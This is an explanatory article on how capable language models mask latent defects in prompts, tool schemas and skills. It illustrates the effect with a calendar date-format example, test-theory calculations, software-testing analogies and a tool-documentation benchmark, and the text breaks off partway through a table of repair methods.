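# Latent defects masked by strong models: how evaluation on a capable model hides faults that appear on weaker ones

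## What it means for a strong model to hide a defect

Developers instruct a large language model inside a software system through written text, such as prompts and tool descriptions. They usually test this text by running a model on it and counting how often the model completes the task correctly, so the success rate depends on both the text and the model. A capable model often completes the task even when the text is incomplete, ambiguous or wrong, and the flaw then goes unnoticed until a less capable model runs on the same text.

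In an invented example, a repair firm gives a model a tool called `book_visit`, which enters a technician's visit in the firm's calendar. The tool schema (the declaration of name, description, parameters and types that a model reads before it calls a tool) has one parameter, `visit_date`, a string with the description "date of the visit". The calendar reads dates with the day first, but the schema doesn't specify this.

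A customer asks for a visit on 5 March. A strong model first lists her existing bookings, one of which is dated 27/02/2026. Since there is no 27th month, the model infers that the day comes first and writes 05/03/2026, and the technician arrives on the right day. A weak model lists the same bookings but doesn't notice the date format. It writes 03/05/2026, in the American order, and the calendar books the visit for 3 May and returns the same confirmation message that the strong model received.

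The schema is an *artefact*, meaning text or structure that somebody writes for a model to use. Other artefacts include prompts, grading rubrics and skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent loads for a kind of task. The missing date format is a *defect*, a property of the artefact that makes correct use depend on the reader's luck or inference. If the firm has tested only with the strong model, the defect is *latent*, meaning it is present but no test has yet produced a failure from it. The strong model's handling of 27/02/2026 is *compensation*, which can also take the form of probing a tool, retrying after an error or working around the trouble. *Masking* is the effect of compensation on the evaluation. The tester sees a success, and if the strong model already scores near the maximum on the test (a ceiling effect), the score has little room to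 reflect the flaw.

The *source model* is the one on which the developer built the artefact, and the *target model* is the one that will run it. Of two models, the strong one has the higher success rate on the task when the artefact is sound. The comparison uses a sound artefact because, if it used a defective one, strong models would tolerate defects by definition.

Phoenix (2026) writes in *Model Downgrade Testing Hardens Agent Skills* that if a skill works only with Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models, the developer has "a good model compensating for bad instructions". The post offers no measurements, so it is best read as a practitioner's hypothesis.

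The date problem is common enough that Anthropic built a feature around it. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* discusses a support-ticket schema that types `due_date` only as a string, which leaves at least three plausible formats open. The schema also leaves unclear whether a reporter's ID looks like "USR-12345" or "12345". In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to tool definitions raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%, so such omissions evidently reduce accuracy even on the company's own models. The tests do not compare a strong model with a weak one, though, so they are evidence of defects but provide little evidence of masking.

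### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers of dependable computers had terms for hidden defects long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as the event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault stays *dormant* until some input, called the activation pattern, makes it produce an error.

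In the calendar case, the missing format is the fault, the string 03/05/2026 in the weak model's call is the error, and the visit on 3 May is the failure. Suppose the weak model always writes the month first and the calendar rejects impossible dates. The fault then stays dormant on 12 of the 365 days in a year, because their dates read the same in either order (5 May is 05/05). Another 132 days produce a booking on the wrong day with a normal confirmation. The remaining 221 produce an error message, because a day number above 12 cannot be a month. After such a message, even a weak model may swap the numbers and succeed, so a test set with only dates after the 12th could leave the defect latent on the weak model too.

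The 132 wrong bookings are *silent failures*, meaning wrong results that arrive with no error, refusal, retry or other visible signal. (Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all. Their "unsignaled failure" is closer to the meaning here.) Phoenix expects small models to fail visibly and large ones to fail silently. That cannot hold in general, because whether a wrong date produces a visible signal depends on what the calendar tool checks.

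Masking is an older term from fault-tolerant computing, where it results from designers systematically using redundancy to compensate for errors. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can conceal a progressive loss of that redundancy, so practical designs generally add error detection. With a language model, nobody designed the redundancy. The booking list happened to contain the date format missing from the schema, an example of what the same paper calls unintentional redundancy. The developer does not know that the system relies on it and may remove the listing step to save time.

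### Kinds of defect

*A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts defects into six groups: specification and intent, input and content, structure and formatting, context and memory, performance and efficiency, and maintainability and engineering. Tian and colleagues built the scheme from published research, vendors' guidelines and their own workshops, so it lists what can go wrong but not how often. Much of the last two groups concerns resource use and upkeep, such as prompts that waste computation. The kinds below are those a capable model might work around. The examples come from Tian and colleagues, except for the endpoints and the moved file, which come from Phoenix.

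| Kind of defect | Example | How a strong model may compensate |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | "Make it better", with no criterion | Picks the likeliest meaning from context |
| Underspecified constraints | "Generate test cases", with no scope or format | Supplies the usual conventions |
| Conflicting instructions | One step requires the staging endpoint, a later one deploys to production | Infers which instruction governs |
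| False information | A prompt promises that a function returns only positive integers, and it can return negative ones | Reads the function, if it has access |
| Missing context | A skill points to a file that has moved | Searches for the file |
| Undefined output format | "Explain the data", where a program expects JSON | Infers the format from the surrounding system |
| Integration mismatch | The prompt prescribes snake_case field names and the parser expects camelCase | Learns of it from a parser error, if one comes back |

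Tian and colleagues propose to treat a defect as a failure mode observed in a specified deployment context, meaning a particular model family, context budget, decoding settings and acceptance criteria. Read strictly, that excludes latent defects, because nobody has observed them causing a failure. The definition given earlier departs from their taxonomy on this point and places the defect in the text, so that it can include latent defects. Their emphasis on deployment context is still right, for reasons given below.

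Models seem to compensate for some kinds of defect much more easily than others. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied underspecification, which they define as the omission of essential requirements such that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. They collected 60 plausible requirements across three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), wrote prompts that each stated only half of a task's requirements, and checked the outputs against all of them. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about the weather where it matters. The overall share for the reasoning model o3-mini was 44.7%, about a fifth higher than for the smaller Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Newer models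 have since overtaken all of these, and the absolute rates have probably changed. The gap between format and conditional requirements is more useful, because a developer who checks a handful of ordinary inputs is unlikely to hit the cases where conditional requirements apply.

### Why the weak model fails

The word "adjudged" in the definition of a fault matters here because, when the weak model books 3 May, someone has to decide whether the cause lies in the schema or in the model. Three different situations can lead to the same wrong booking.

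Suppose the calendar counts days in the time zone of a head office abroad, and nothing the model can read mentions it. Or suppose the schema prescribes month-first dates, but the calendar reads them day first. A strong model cannot learn either fact by reading, so it fails along with the weak one unless it gets lucky or can probe, for example by making a booking and reading it back. Defects of this kind tend to surface on the source model already, and they stay masked only where the environment lets a model discover the truth.

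In the original case, the schema omits something that a competent reader would infer. The strong model infers it but the weaker model does not, and most masking presumably happens in cases like this.

In a contrasting case, the schema states the format as DD/MM/YYYY, and the customer asks for the second Tuesday after Easter. The weak model gets the format right but the day wrong. The artefact is sound, but the model is below the *capability floor*, the level of ability below which a model fails the task even with a sound artefact. Apache Magpie, an open-source project, uses the phrase in its advice to skill authors to describe what a step demands of any model, such as vision input or multi-step tool use. Adding text to the schema will not help, and Phoenix advises accepting in such cases that the skill needs a stronger model.

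The line between an inferable omission and the capability floor is blurred, because inferring a missing fact is itself an ability and a model may manage it in eight runs out of ten. In practice, an evaluator can tell them apart by stating the missing fact and running the weak model again.

### Is a short artefact a defective one?

Good writing leaves out what the reader can work out, so one can object that an inferable omission is concision, not a defect. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* tells authors to add only information Claude does not already have. It recommends a 50-token instruction that names a PDF library and shows how to use it over a 150-token version that first explains what a PDF is. Nobody would report the shorter version as faulty for omitting that explanation.

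Experiments also support the objection. As Yang and colleagues added requirements to a single prompt, accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19%. They also found that models met 65.2% of the requirements drawn from developers' existing prompts without being told to, which suggests that much of the content of those prompts was redundant for the models tested.

Whether an omission is a defect depends on the intended reader. The same Anthropic guide warns that "What works perfectly for Opus might need more detail for Haiku" (the small, cheap model in the family), and tells authors to test a skill on every model they plan to use. The missing date format is harmless in a system that will only ever run the strong model with the booking list in view. It becomes a defect when a weaker model takes over the job, even if no one has edited the text.

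This reply seems correct, but it does not cover false or contradictory statements, which are defects for every reader. It also requires the developer to know which model will read the prompt, and a model's name is not always enough, because behavior can change between versions. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions within two model families and found that 5.9% of requirements left unstated in the prompt regressed by more than 20% after an update, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable outputs.

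Developers also can't solve the problem just by writing prompts for the weakest model. Long lists of requirements caused the largest loss on the smaller Llama model, even though it needs more spelled out. The remedy in the same paper is to optimise the prompt so that it states only the requirements the model does not already meet. This cut prompt length by 43% and improved accuracy. However, it also fits the prompt closely to one model, and any requirement the optimiser drops may be a latent defect that appears when the prompt is used with another model.

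### How an artefact comes to run on another model

Sometimes a developer has to change models because the current one is being retired. Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations* to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Requests to a retired model fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was retired on 30 November 2026, and Opus 4.5 is due to follow on 22 January 2027. The recommended replacements are newer models, so retirement mostly moves artefacts to more capable models, where changed default behaviour is a bigger worry than lost capability.

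Work can also move to a weaker model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer can name up to three fallback models for times when the main one is overloaded or unavailable, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*. The same short name can also select different models: `sonnet` selects Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's own interface and Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock. If safety checks flag a request to Opus 5.5, it may re-run on a less capable model in the same conversation, and a file or a search result can trigger the switch, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.

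Cost is the usual reason for giving a job to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends routing suitable tasks to cheaper models like Haiku through sub-agents, which are assistants that the main agent starts for a side task. Each sub-agent has its own context window, so if the strong model in the calendar example delegates the booking to a weaker one, the weaker model won't see the list containing 27/02/2026 unless the strong model copies it into the request.

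## Why a high score can carry little information about the artefact

When a developer moves a job to a cheaper model, the only evidence that the artefact is ready is usually its score on the previous model. Test theory, the statistics behind school examinations and psychological tests, gives a way to calculate how much information that score carries about the artefact.

Georg Rasch's 1960 model, the simplest in the field, assigns each test-taker a number for ability and each question a number for difficulty. Researchers now use it with language models as the test-takers. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on it to analyse how 1,348 models answered 5,761 reasoning questions. The Rasch model predicts the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure.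 Log-odds of −2, 0 and 2 correspond to success rates of 12%, 50% and 88%.

A defect makes a task harder, so its cost can enter as one more term:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty − cost of the defect

A question's difficulty can be split into contributions from its features, a practice that *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces to Fischer's linear logistic test model of 1973. Here the feature is a defect in the artefact, and its contribution is zero when the artefact is sound.

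Suppose that the missing date format in the repair firm's schema lowers the log-odds of success by 2, which multiplies the odds of failure by about 7.4. (The values here are invented.) For a strong model whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 5, the success rate falls from 99.3% to 95.3%. For a weak model with a margin of 1.5, it falls from 81.8% to 37.8%. Both models have the same drop in log-odds, but the strong model loses 4 percentage points and the weak one 44, because the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities flattens near 100%.

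A small drop takes many runs to detect. If p₁ is the success rate with the sound version and p₂ the rate with the flawed one, a standard approximation for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level is:

runs per version = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives about 245 runs per version on the strong model and about 16 on the weak one.

Many test suites are far smaller than 245 cases. The strong model passes every case in a 20-case suite about 38% of the time with the flawed schema, compared with 87% with a sound one, so a perfect score is only 2.3 times as likely when the schema is sound. If a developer initially put the probability of a defect this size at 50%, a perfect score should lower that estimate only to 30%.

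A score of 16 out of 20 on the weak model looks worse but is much better evidence that the schema is sound, because that score is about 1,700 times as likely with the sound schema as with the flawed one. However, this calculation uses the weak model's success rate on a sound schema, which the developer rarely knows. Without that number, a poor score could equally mean that the task is too hard. Comparing two versions of the artefact on the same model avoids the problem, but the developer then needs some idea of what to repair.

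None of this makes the defect harmless on the strong model. Over 10,000 bookings, the expected number of failures rises from 67 to 474.

### Why the best detector is in the middle

The same equation shows why the weakest available model isn't the best choice for testing, even if weaker models are more sensitive to defects. The table keeps the penalty from the defect at 2 and varies only the margin between ability and difficulty.

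| Ability minus difficulty | Success, sound artefact | Success, flawed artefact | Drop in points | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 4.1 | 245 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 73.1% | 22.2 | 39 |
| 1.5 | 81.8% | 37.8% | 44.0 | 16 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 | 15 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 4.7% | 22.2 | 39 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 4.1 | 245 |

A model with a margin of −3 is well below the capability floor. It fails 95% of the time even with a sound schema, so the defect can remove almost no successes, and the tester needs as many runs to detect the defect as on the strong model. The most sensitive detector here is a model with a margin of 1, because the defect lowers its success rate from well above one half to well below it.

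Benchmark designers use the same property to choose questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) measures a question's usefulness by its Fisher information, which is how precisely an answer lets us estimate the test-taker's ability. It is highest for questions whose difficulty is close to that ability. A tester can therefore reach the middle of the scale either by running the unchanged artefact on a weaker model, which is called a downgrade test, or by giving the strong model harder cases. The harder cases must still depend on the flawed part of the artefact. Bookings that involve three technicians and a public holiday are harder, but they won't expose the missing date format if they all fall on 5 May.

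The equation also assumes that a single number describes each model's ability, but real models don't fit this assumption. Luo and colleagues compare two models with 70 billion parameters each, OpenBuddy and Smaug, whose totals differ by only seven correct answers out of 5,761. OpenBuddy does better on questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug does better on logical deductions about three objects. Two smaller models differed by four correct answers on a set of 250 questions, yet one led by about 30 points where the right option was A, and the other by about 35 points where it was C. A defect could likewise affect a particular model badly for reasons unrelated to its general ability. The table therefore shows roughly how sensitivity varies with success rate, but a developer can't use a model's leaderboard rank to predict how it will handle a given schema.

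### Ceiling effect or compensation?

So far the defect has lowered every model's log-odds of success by the same amount. The strong model hides it only through a ceiling effect, because its success rate is so close to the maximum. But the strong model in the calendar example also infers the format from the booking list. If strong models regularly do this, they are truly compensating for the defect, and it lowers their log-odds less than those of weaker models.

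The difference matters when the work gets harder. Suppose the firm gives the strong model more complicated bookings, on which its margin is 1.5 instead of 5. If the defect still lowers the margin by 2, the model's success rate falls to 37.8%, as the weak model's did. If compensation has limited the loss to 0.5, the rate falls only to 73.1%. The developer cannot count on a ceiling effect to protect real work, because it depends on easy tests, but compensation does protect that work for as long as the strong model runs the job and can see the information it needs to compensate.

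A developer cannot distinguish the two explanations from percentages alone. One who saw the strong model lose 4 points and the weak one lose 44 might conclude that the strong model had worked around the defect, although in this example the defect was constructed to have the same underlying effect on both. The same problem arises in psychology experiments. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that a difference between effects measured in response probability means little until the researcher specifies how probability maps onto the underlying quantity of interest. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, warn that such differences can appear or disappear with the choice of scale, and they list floor and ceiling effects among the situations where this can happen. So when a stronger model solves a family of tasks despite a planted defect, the result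 is consistent with either explanation.

To tell a ceiling effect from compensation by the strong model, an experimenter has to run the sound and flawed versions of the artefact on both models, with the same cases. For each model, the log-odds of success with the sound version minus the log-odds with the flawed version estimates how much the defect hurts performance. Equal differences suggest a ceiling effect, and a smaller difference on the strong model suggests compensation. This comparison assumes that log-odds are the right scale, which is reasonable for outcomes that are either right or wrong.

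The comparison takes many runs if the strong model rarely fails, because the estimate for that model then depends on only a few failures. Suppose the defect lowers the margin by 2 on the weak model and by 0.5 on the strong one. With margins of 1.5 and 5, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes roughly 900 runs per version on each model. Harder cases that bring the strong model's margin down to 1.5 as well reduce this to roughly 80. This works only if the harder cases don't change how easily the model can infer the missing fact, so they should keep the booking list, or whatever else reveals the format, the same.

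Test theory can also describe compensation in terms of *discrimination*, which the two-parameter version of the Rasch model uses to measure how sharply success on a question depends on ability. The two models in this example are 3.5 apart in log-odds with the sound schema and 5 apart with the flawed one, because the flaw lowers the weak model's log-odds by 2 and the strong model's by 0.5. The flaw makes booking a better test of ability, which is undesirable in a tool that cheaper models are supposed to use.

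The mathematics does not guarantee that a flaw has a smaller effect on a more capable model. The effect could be larger, for instance if an artefact contains a false instruction that a strong model follows exactly and a weak model overlooks. Suppose the flaw reduces the log-odds of success by 1 for the weak model and by 4 for the strong one. The weak model then falls from 81.8% to 62.2%, and the strong one from 99.3% to 73.1%. Because the flaw affects the strong model more, a developer who relied on the weak one would underestimate the problem. If the reduction for the strong model were greater than 4.5, the strong model would do worse than the weak one on the flawed artefact.

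A reversal like that would be stronger evidence than a difference in the size of the drops. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction *removable* if some transformation of the outcome scale makes the effects additive. No such transformation exists when a change helps one group on average and harms another. So if an edit to a skill raises one model's success rate and lowers another's, the experimenter can rule out a ceiling effect as the sole cause without choosing a scale.

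### How ordinary programs hide their faults

The test-theory model represents everything that happens between reading a schema and booking a visit as a single number. Software engineers have a more detailed account of why a faulty program can pass its tests. *PIE* (Voas, 1992) presents a technique that estimates three probabilities for each part of a program: that it runs (execution), that it affects the program's data (infection), and that the affected data changes the output (propagation). The technique measures *testability*, which *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research* (Voas and Miller, 1991) defines as the tendency of code to reveal its faults during random testing.

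A failure requires execution, infection and propagation, in that order. Voas and Miller estimate the probability of each by experiment. To measure execution, a tester counts how often random inputs reach a given line. To measure infection, the tester makes small changes to the line and counts how often the data comes out different. If this happens in 345 out of 1,000 executions, the estimate is 0.345. To measure propagation, the tester stops the program after the line, puts a random value into a variable, resumes, and checks whether the output changes. If it does not, Voas and Miller call the error *cancelled*.

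Engineers call it *coincidental correctness* when a faulty program runs its defective code and still produces the right output. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad et al., 2018) distinguishes a weak form, where the faulty code runs but the program's data stays correct, from a strong form, where the data becomes wrong but the output is still right. Its example of the weak form is a function that should return the median of three numbers, x, y and z, but on one line returns y instead of x. For the inputs 2, 1 and 3, it wrongly returns 1. For 3, 3 and 5, it runs the same line but returns the correct answer because x and y are equal.

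*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the strong form. A program should add 2 to a number but multiplies it by 3, and a later line keeps only the remainder after division by 4. With an input of 5, the faulty program computes 15 and the correct one 7, but both leave a remainder of 3, so the test passes. With an input of 4, the remainders are 0 and 2, so the test fails.

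All three steps have counterparts when a model reads the firm's schema:

- Execution requires a task that depends on the missing format. A model reads the whole schema every time, but a test case that only cancels a visit never requires it to write a date.
- Infection requires the model to write the wrong string. On 5 May (05/05) it can't, which is the same accident as in the median example. On other dates the strong model infers the format.
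- Propagation requires the wrong string to affect the result that the test checks. If the calendar rejects 03/25/2026 and the weak model then swaps the numbers, a test that looks only at the final calendar records a success.

A model's ability affects the second and third steps, because a stronger model makes fewer wrong calls and recovers from them more often. The first step depends on the choice of test cases, and a weaker model does little to improve it. Suppose only one case in ten requires a date. Using the earlier figures, revealing the defect would then take about 8,200 runs per version with the strong model and about 1,300 with the weak one. Switching to the weak model still helps, but writing more cases that require dates would help much more.

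Two studies of the same collection of real Java faults show how common masking is in conventional software. Abou Assi and colleagues added checks to 395 faulty programs and found 38.1 times as many tests with strong coincidental correctness as failing tests. Strong coincidental correctness was more common in tests that exercise large parts of a system than in unit tests. Jahangirova and colleagues generated new inputs and measured how often corrupted data failed to reach the point of observation. The rate was 0% for single methods and 11.4% for a complete program, a JavaScript compiler with 132 real faults. These figures measure different things, but both studies found that masking grows as the check moves further from the fault. Abou Assi and colleagues also traced the errors in two other programs and found that all the cancellations happened after the program had left the faulty function.

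An evaluation that checks only whether an agent completed its task is about as far from the fault as a test can be. Jahangirova and colleagues advise people testing whole systems to check intermediate steps too. In the calendar example, that means checking the date string in each tool call as well as the final booking.

Voas and Miller also suggest a simple warning sign, a high ratio of a step's possible inputs to its possible outputs. Such a step, for example taking a remainder, tends to hide faults. Pass/fail grading is an extreme case, since it reduces every possible transcript to one of two values.

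The comparison is imperfect because a remainder hides an error by discarding information, whereas a strong model usually avoids or repairs one by using additional information, such as the dates of earlier bookings. The model's success is less of a coincidence than the Java program's, but a change to an unrelated part of the system may still expose the hidden defect, as Abou Assi and colleagues warn.

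### How tolerance lets defects accumulate

Masked defects that are minor on their own can accumulate when a developer makes many small edits and tests each one on a strong model. Suppose three successive edits to a skill each introduce a defect that lowers the log-odds of success by 1. The strong model's success rate falls from 99.3% to 98.2%, then 95.3%, then 88.1%. Detecting the first drop would take about 1,500 runs per version, so the developer probably accepts the edit and compares the next one against a version that is already flawed. On the weak model, the same three edits reduce the success rate from 81.8% to 18.2%.

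Internet engineers have argued about this process for decades. Under the Internet Protocol specification of January 1980, software should be conservative in what it sends and liberal in what it receives. This advice became known as the robustness principle, or Postel's law, after the engineer Jon Postel. The specification's stated reason was that readers might interpret its text differently, so the principle was a remedy for imperfect instructions from the beginning.

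*On the Design of Application Protocols* (Rose, 2001) explains how tolerating faulty messages can backfire. A new program usually communicates with only some of the existing ones at first. If those are liberal, they accept its faulty messages and nobody notices the errors. The program spreads, other programs go through the same process, and eventually some of them encounter a stricter program and fail. An artefact that has run only on strong models may likewise contain faults that go unnoticed until it runs on a weaker one.

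*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), published by the Internet Architecture Board as RFC 9413, is the fullest criticism of tolerating unexpected input. It describes a feedback cycle in which programs tolerate an error, the error becomes entrenched, and every new program then has to tolerate it too. For example, some servers broke off encrypted connections if the client's opening message ended with an empty extension. The fault was in the servers, but they were so widespread that client developers had to arrange their messages to avoid it. Thomson and Schinazi conclude that tolerating unexpected input "conceals problems, making it harder, if not impossible, to fix them later". They recommend "virtuous intolerance", meaning that software should stop with a clear error when it receives something the specification does not cover, so that someone fixes the fault.

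The case for tolerance is serious. RFC 1122, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Robustness Principle*, credits it with "enormous benefits in robustness and interoperability" and warns of chaos if software is unprepared for faulty messages. In *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered*, published in Communications of the ACM, Eric Allman, who wrote the mail program Sendmail, argues that tolerance also makes change easier. If every program insisted that a reserved field contain zero, engineers could hardly ever introduce a new version that uses the field. He still concludes that the principle needs moderation. Tolerance is also the only option for a reader who cannot correct the writer. *Postel's Law again* (2017) makes this argument for digital preservation, where an archive has to accept whatever old files it receives.

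Thomson and Schinazi concede that a deployed protocol is far more useful than a perfect specification, and they limit their advice to systems whose owners can update them. The board's approval was "broad but not unanimous", because some engineers doubted that the advice applies as widely as the document suggests.

That limit helps to distinguish between cases involving language models. The repair firm wrote its own schema and can add the date format in a minute, so it gains little by leaving the model to guess. An agent that uses tool descriptions from outside companies is closer to the archive, since its developer may be unable to correct them. Even the repair firm would want the strong model to keep inferring dates while customers are waiting for a technician. The criticism applies to tolerance that leaves the fault in place, and a developer can be tolerant in production and strict in testing.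 Allman mentions that some protocol implementations include deliberately strict testing modules to find faults that ordinary programs would accept.

A weak model can do a similar job for a schema, but more crudely, because it may fail silently where a strict module rejects a bad message and can report what is wrong with it. A closer equivalent of the strict module is a calendar tool that accepts only dates with the month spelled out and returns an error for anything else.

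## Experiments that remove information the model needs

The calculations above used invented numbers. An experimenter can measure the effect of a real omission by removing one piece of information from a working artefact and running both versions on more than one model.

*SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) removes information from tool documentation. It covers 20 tools and 344 tasks. Each tool has two descriptions, one with a single planted defect and one that states the missing rule. Both describe the same program, which follows that rule. An answer key gives the correct result for each task and the number of calls needed to reach it.

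Nine of the defects concern the tool's output, where the tool returns a well-formed number but the description doesn't explain what it means. Five concern parameters that depend on one another, four concern the form of a value (the repair firm's date format would belong here), and two concern limits on what the tool accepts. Huang ran two OpenAI models released in July 2026, gpt-5.6-luna (Luna) and the stronger gpt-5.6-sol (Sol).

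### Counting calls as well as answers

An unclear description may lead a model to make three calls where one would do and still answer correctly. A success rate does not register the extra work, so Huang uses a cost index:

cost index = calls charged / calls needed

A correct answer adds the number of calls the model made. A wrong answer adds 25, the most a session allows, even if the model made fewer. A perfect index is 1.

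Suppose ten tasks need one call each. A model that makes three calls on every task and always answers correctly has an index of 3. A model that makes one call on every task but gets one answer wrong has an index of 3.4, because the wrong answer counts as 25 calls and the other nine tasks add one each, for a total of 34 over ten tasks. One error in ten therefore raises the index more than tripling the calls on every task does. In Huang's data, the penalty for wrong answers makes up 93–97% of every total, so the index is mostly an error rate on another scale, as Huang concedes.

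A second measure counts calls only on tasks the model solved. On 60 tasks that Luna solved with every version of the descriptions in one comparison, it made 1.43 calls per correct answer with the flawed text and 1.02 with the corrected text. Luna used the extra 0.4 calls to compensate for the flaws, on tasks that a pass/fail test would score as perfect.

### Is the defect to blame?

A poor result with a flawed description could also mean that the task is too hard. To rule this out, Huang requires the corrected description to bring the model close to the ideal number of calls. In one run, the corrected descriptions reduced Luna's overall index from 13.35 to 1.20, so nearly all the excess came from the defects rather than the capability floor. One tool missed this target in all six Luna runs, with an index of up to 1.46, because its corrected description advertises a confirming call that the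 task doesn't need. Five others missed it in some runs. Three of these had one or two unfinished sessions at worst, and the other two exceeded the ideal by at most 17%.

An earlier benchmark by Huang failed this check. Even with perfect documentation, the model used 3.4 times the ideal number of calls and completed only 51 of 60 tasks, so Huang didn't use that benchmark to compare repair methods.

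The results also vary a good deal between evaluations of the same description. Huang compared pairs of such evaluations and found that in 95% of cases the ratio of their costs was between 0.64 and 1.56 on Luna, and between 0.71 and 1.41 on Sol. A developer who counts any cost reduction of more than 10% as an improvement would wrongly find an improvement in 11.9% of these comparisons on Luna.

Huang at first estimated this noise only from tools that no repair method had edited. On Sol, the estimated rate of false improvements was zero, while direct measurement gave 9.2%. The unedited tools were the ones with steady results, probably because repair methods are more likely to edit tools with erratic results.

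### Four tools out of twenty

With the flawed descriptions, four of the 20 tools had an index below 1.35 on Sol but cost between 4.0 and 18.3 times the ideal on Luna. The models' costs differ by a factor of at least 3 on each of these tools, which is well outside the noise. The defects in the other 16 tools were visible on both models.

If a tool's tasks need one call each, an index of 1.35 means at most 1.5% of answers are wrong, an index of 4.0 means about 12%, and an index of 18.3 means about 70%. A developer who tested these four tools only on Sol would have found almost nothing wrong, but Luna would then have failed on about 12% to 70% of tasks, depending on the tool.

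A ceiling effect alone is unlikely to explain Sol's low error rate on the most damaging of the four defects. Luna's error rate averages about 0.8% with corrected descriptions and rises to 70% with this defect, which lowers its log-odds of success by about 5.7. If the defect lowered Sol's log-odds by the same amount and Sol still gave at most 1.5% wrong answers, Sol would have to fail only about once in 20,000 tasks with the corrected description. It seems more likely that Sol worked out the missing rule. It can't have used much trial and error, because an index of 1.35 allows only about one extra call for every three necessary ones.

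However, the models also differed in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Luna ran at low effort and Sol at medium. With more reasoning, Luna might have inferred the same rules, but the experiment has no runs with the settings matched or swapped. If effort explains the result, a developer could expose a latent defect by turning down the effort on the same model to save money.

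One of the four tools, `effective_access`, provides weaker evidence than the others. Even with the corrected description, Luna missed the ideal in five of six runs, at worst by a factor of three, so part of the gap is due to Luna's limited ability.

The figure of four in 20 does not generalize well to other documentation. Even with a random sample of 20 tools, the 95% interval would run from about 8% to 42%, and Huang's sample was not random. Huang planted the defects and picked the tools from 100 candidates, partly because their rules were hard to guess. Two working engineers reviewed all 20 with Huang to confirm that a competent engineer would not guess the rules. One early candidate required a date window with both ends specified. The model followed these rules even though they were undocumented, because they are common in software. The selection removed masked defects like this one before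 the experiment began, so the proportion in ordinary documentation could be much higher.

The cut-off also affects the count. Another tool, `account_link`, had an index of 1.66 on Sol, which for one-call tasks means that at most 3% of answers were wrong. Huang counts it among the 16 whose defect still shows, but many developers would have accepted the tool.

### Do the defects disappear, or only the failures?

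Huang calls a tool a *dud* for a given model if the model solves the tool's tasks even with the flawed description. Huang proposes that benchmarks list their duds and leave them out of the average, because a tool with no room for improvement dilutes the results of every repair method. Four tools were duds on Sol, and Huang concludes from them that as models improve, documentation defects remain in production systems but "disappear from our ability to measure them".

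Changing the model leaves the defects in the documentation, but whether they still do harm depends on which model serves the customers. If a firm tests on Sol, the stronger model, and runs Luna in production, Huang's conclusion is right, because the tests look clean and customers get wrong answers. If the firm uses Sol for both, the four defects cause almost no failures in testing or production for as long as Sol stays in use, at least on tasks like Huang's. If it uses Luna for both, the defects are as easy to measure as before.

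Huang infers the conclusion from the benchmark, without data from production. It applies to four tools, and the other 16 defects remained measurable on the stronger model. It also assumes that the tester abandons the old model for the new one. A benchmark designer who wants to rank repair methods on the latest model can no longer use the four tools, but a developer who keeps a cheaper model for testing still can.

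### Wrong answers without a warning

Huang counted a wrong answer as silent if the session contained no rejected call, refusal or retry. On Luna, 857 of 1,597 wrong answers (54%) were silent, and on Sol 153 of 303 (50%). The difference could be due to chance. These figures don't support Phoenix's expectation that small models fail visibly and large ones silently.

It was also hard to predict which defects would cause silent failures. Huang expected 13 defects to cause them, but six of those mostly produced visible signs of trouble. Four of the seven defects from other classes were mostly silent.

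The error message a model receives after a mistake makes a large difference. Two of the tools are identical except that one explains how to proceed when it rejects a call. Luna's index was 11.6 with the helpful message and 25.0 without it, and for one-call tasks an index of 25 means that every answer was wrong. A weak model can therefore compensate for a missing fact if it receives that fact in time, and some of the tolerance that a tester attributes to a model may come from the tool's error messages.

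Huang found a similar case in documentation written by other people. τ-bench, a public benchmark in which agents handle customer service, includes an order-lookup tool whose description notes that order numbers begin with a "#". With the original text, the agent made the ideal number of calls on all seven tools that Huang tested. When Huang deleted the note and its example, the number of calls for that tool rose to 17.4 times the ideal. Deleting the maintainers' other clarifications revealed no problems with the other tools. Someone reading the full text would have had trouble telling which sentence was essential.

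### How far automatic repair gets

If transcripts contain evidence of a defect, software might use them to repair the description. Huang compared five methods on Luna by the share of the excess cost that each removed. Removing 100% would bring the index down to 1.

| Repair method | What it reads | Excess cost removed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyTool | The tool schema only | 1.0% | −10.3% to 12.3% |
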